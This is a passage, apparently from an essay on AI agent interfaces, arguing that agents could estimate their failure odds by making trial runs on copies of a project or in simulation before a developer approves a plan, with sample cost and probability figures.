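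No interface in the table shows how likely the agent is to finish the task or depart from its plan. The studies also didn't ask people to estimate these odds, so it is unclear how accurate their expectations were. A language model could include a percentage in its plan, but like the plan itself, the percentage would only be a forecast unless someone had checked it against actual runs.

For software, the agent could make those runs on copies of the project before the developer approves the plan. If one run in ten goes wrong in a particular way, 20 runs have an 88% chance of including at least one such failure. At Waypoint's average cost, 20 runs would cost about $83, which is too expensive for a small bug fix but might be worthwhile before a change to a payment system. An agent that books travel or sends emails would need a simulation for its trial runs, and the odds would be only as accurate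 as the simulation.
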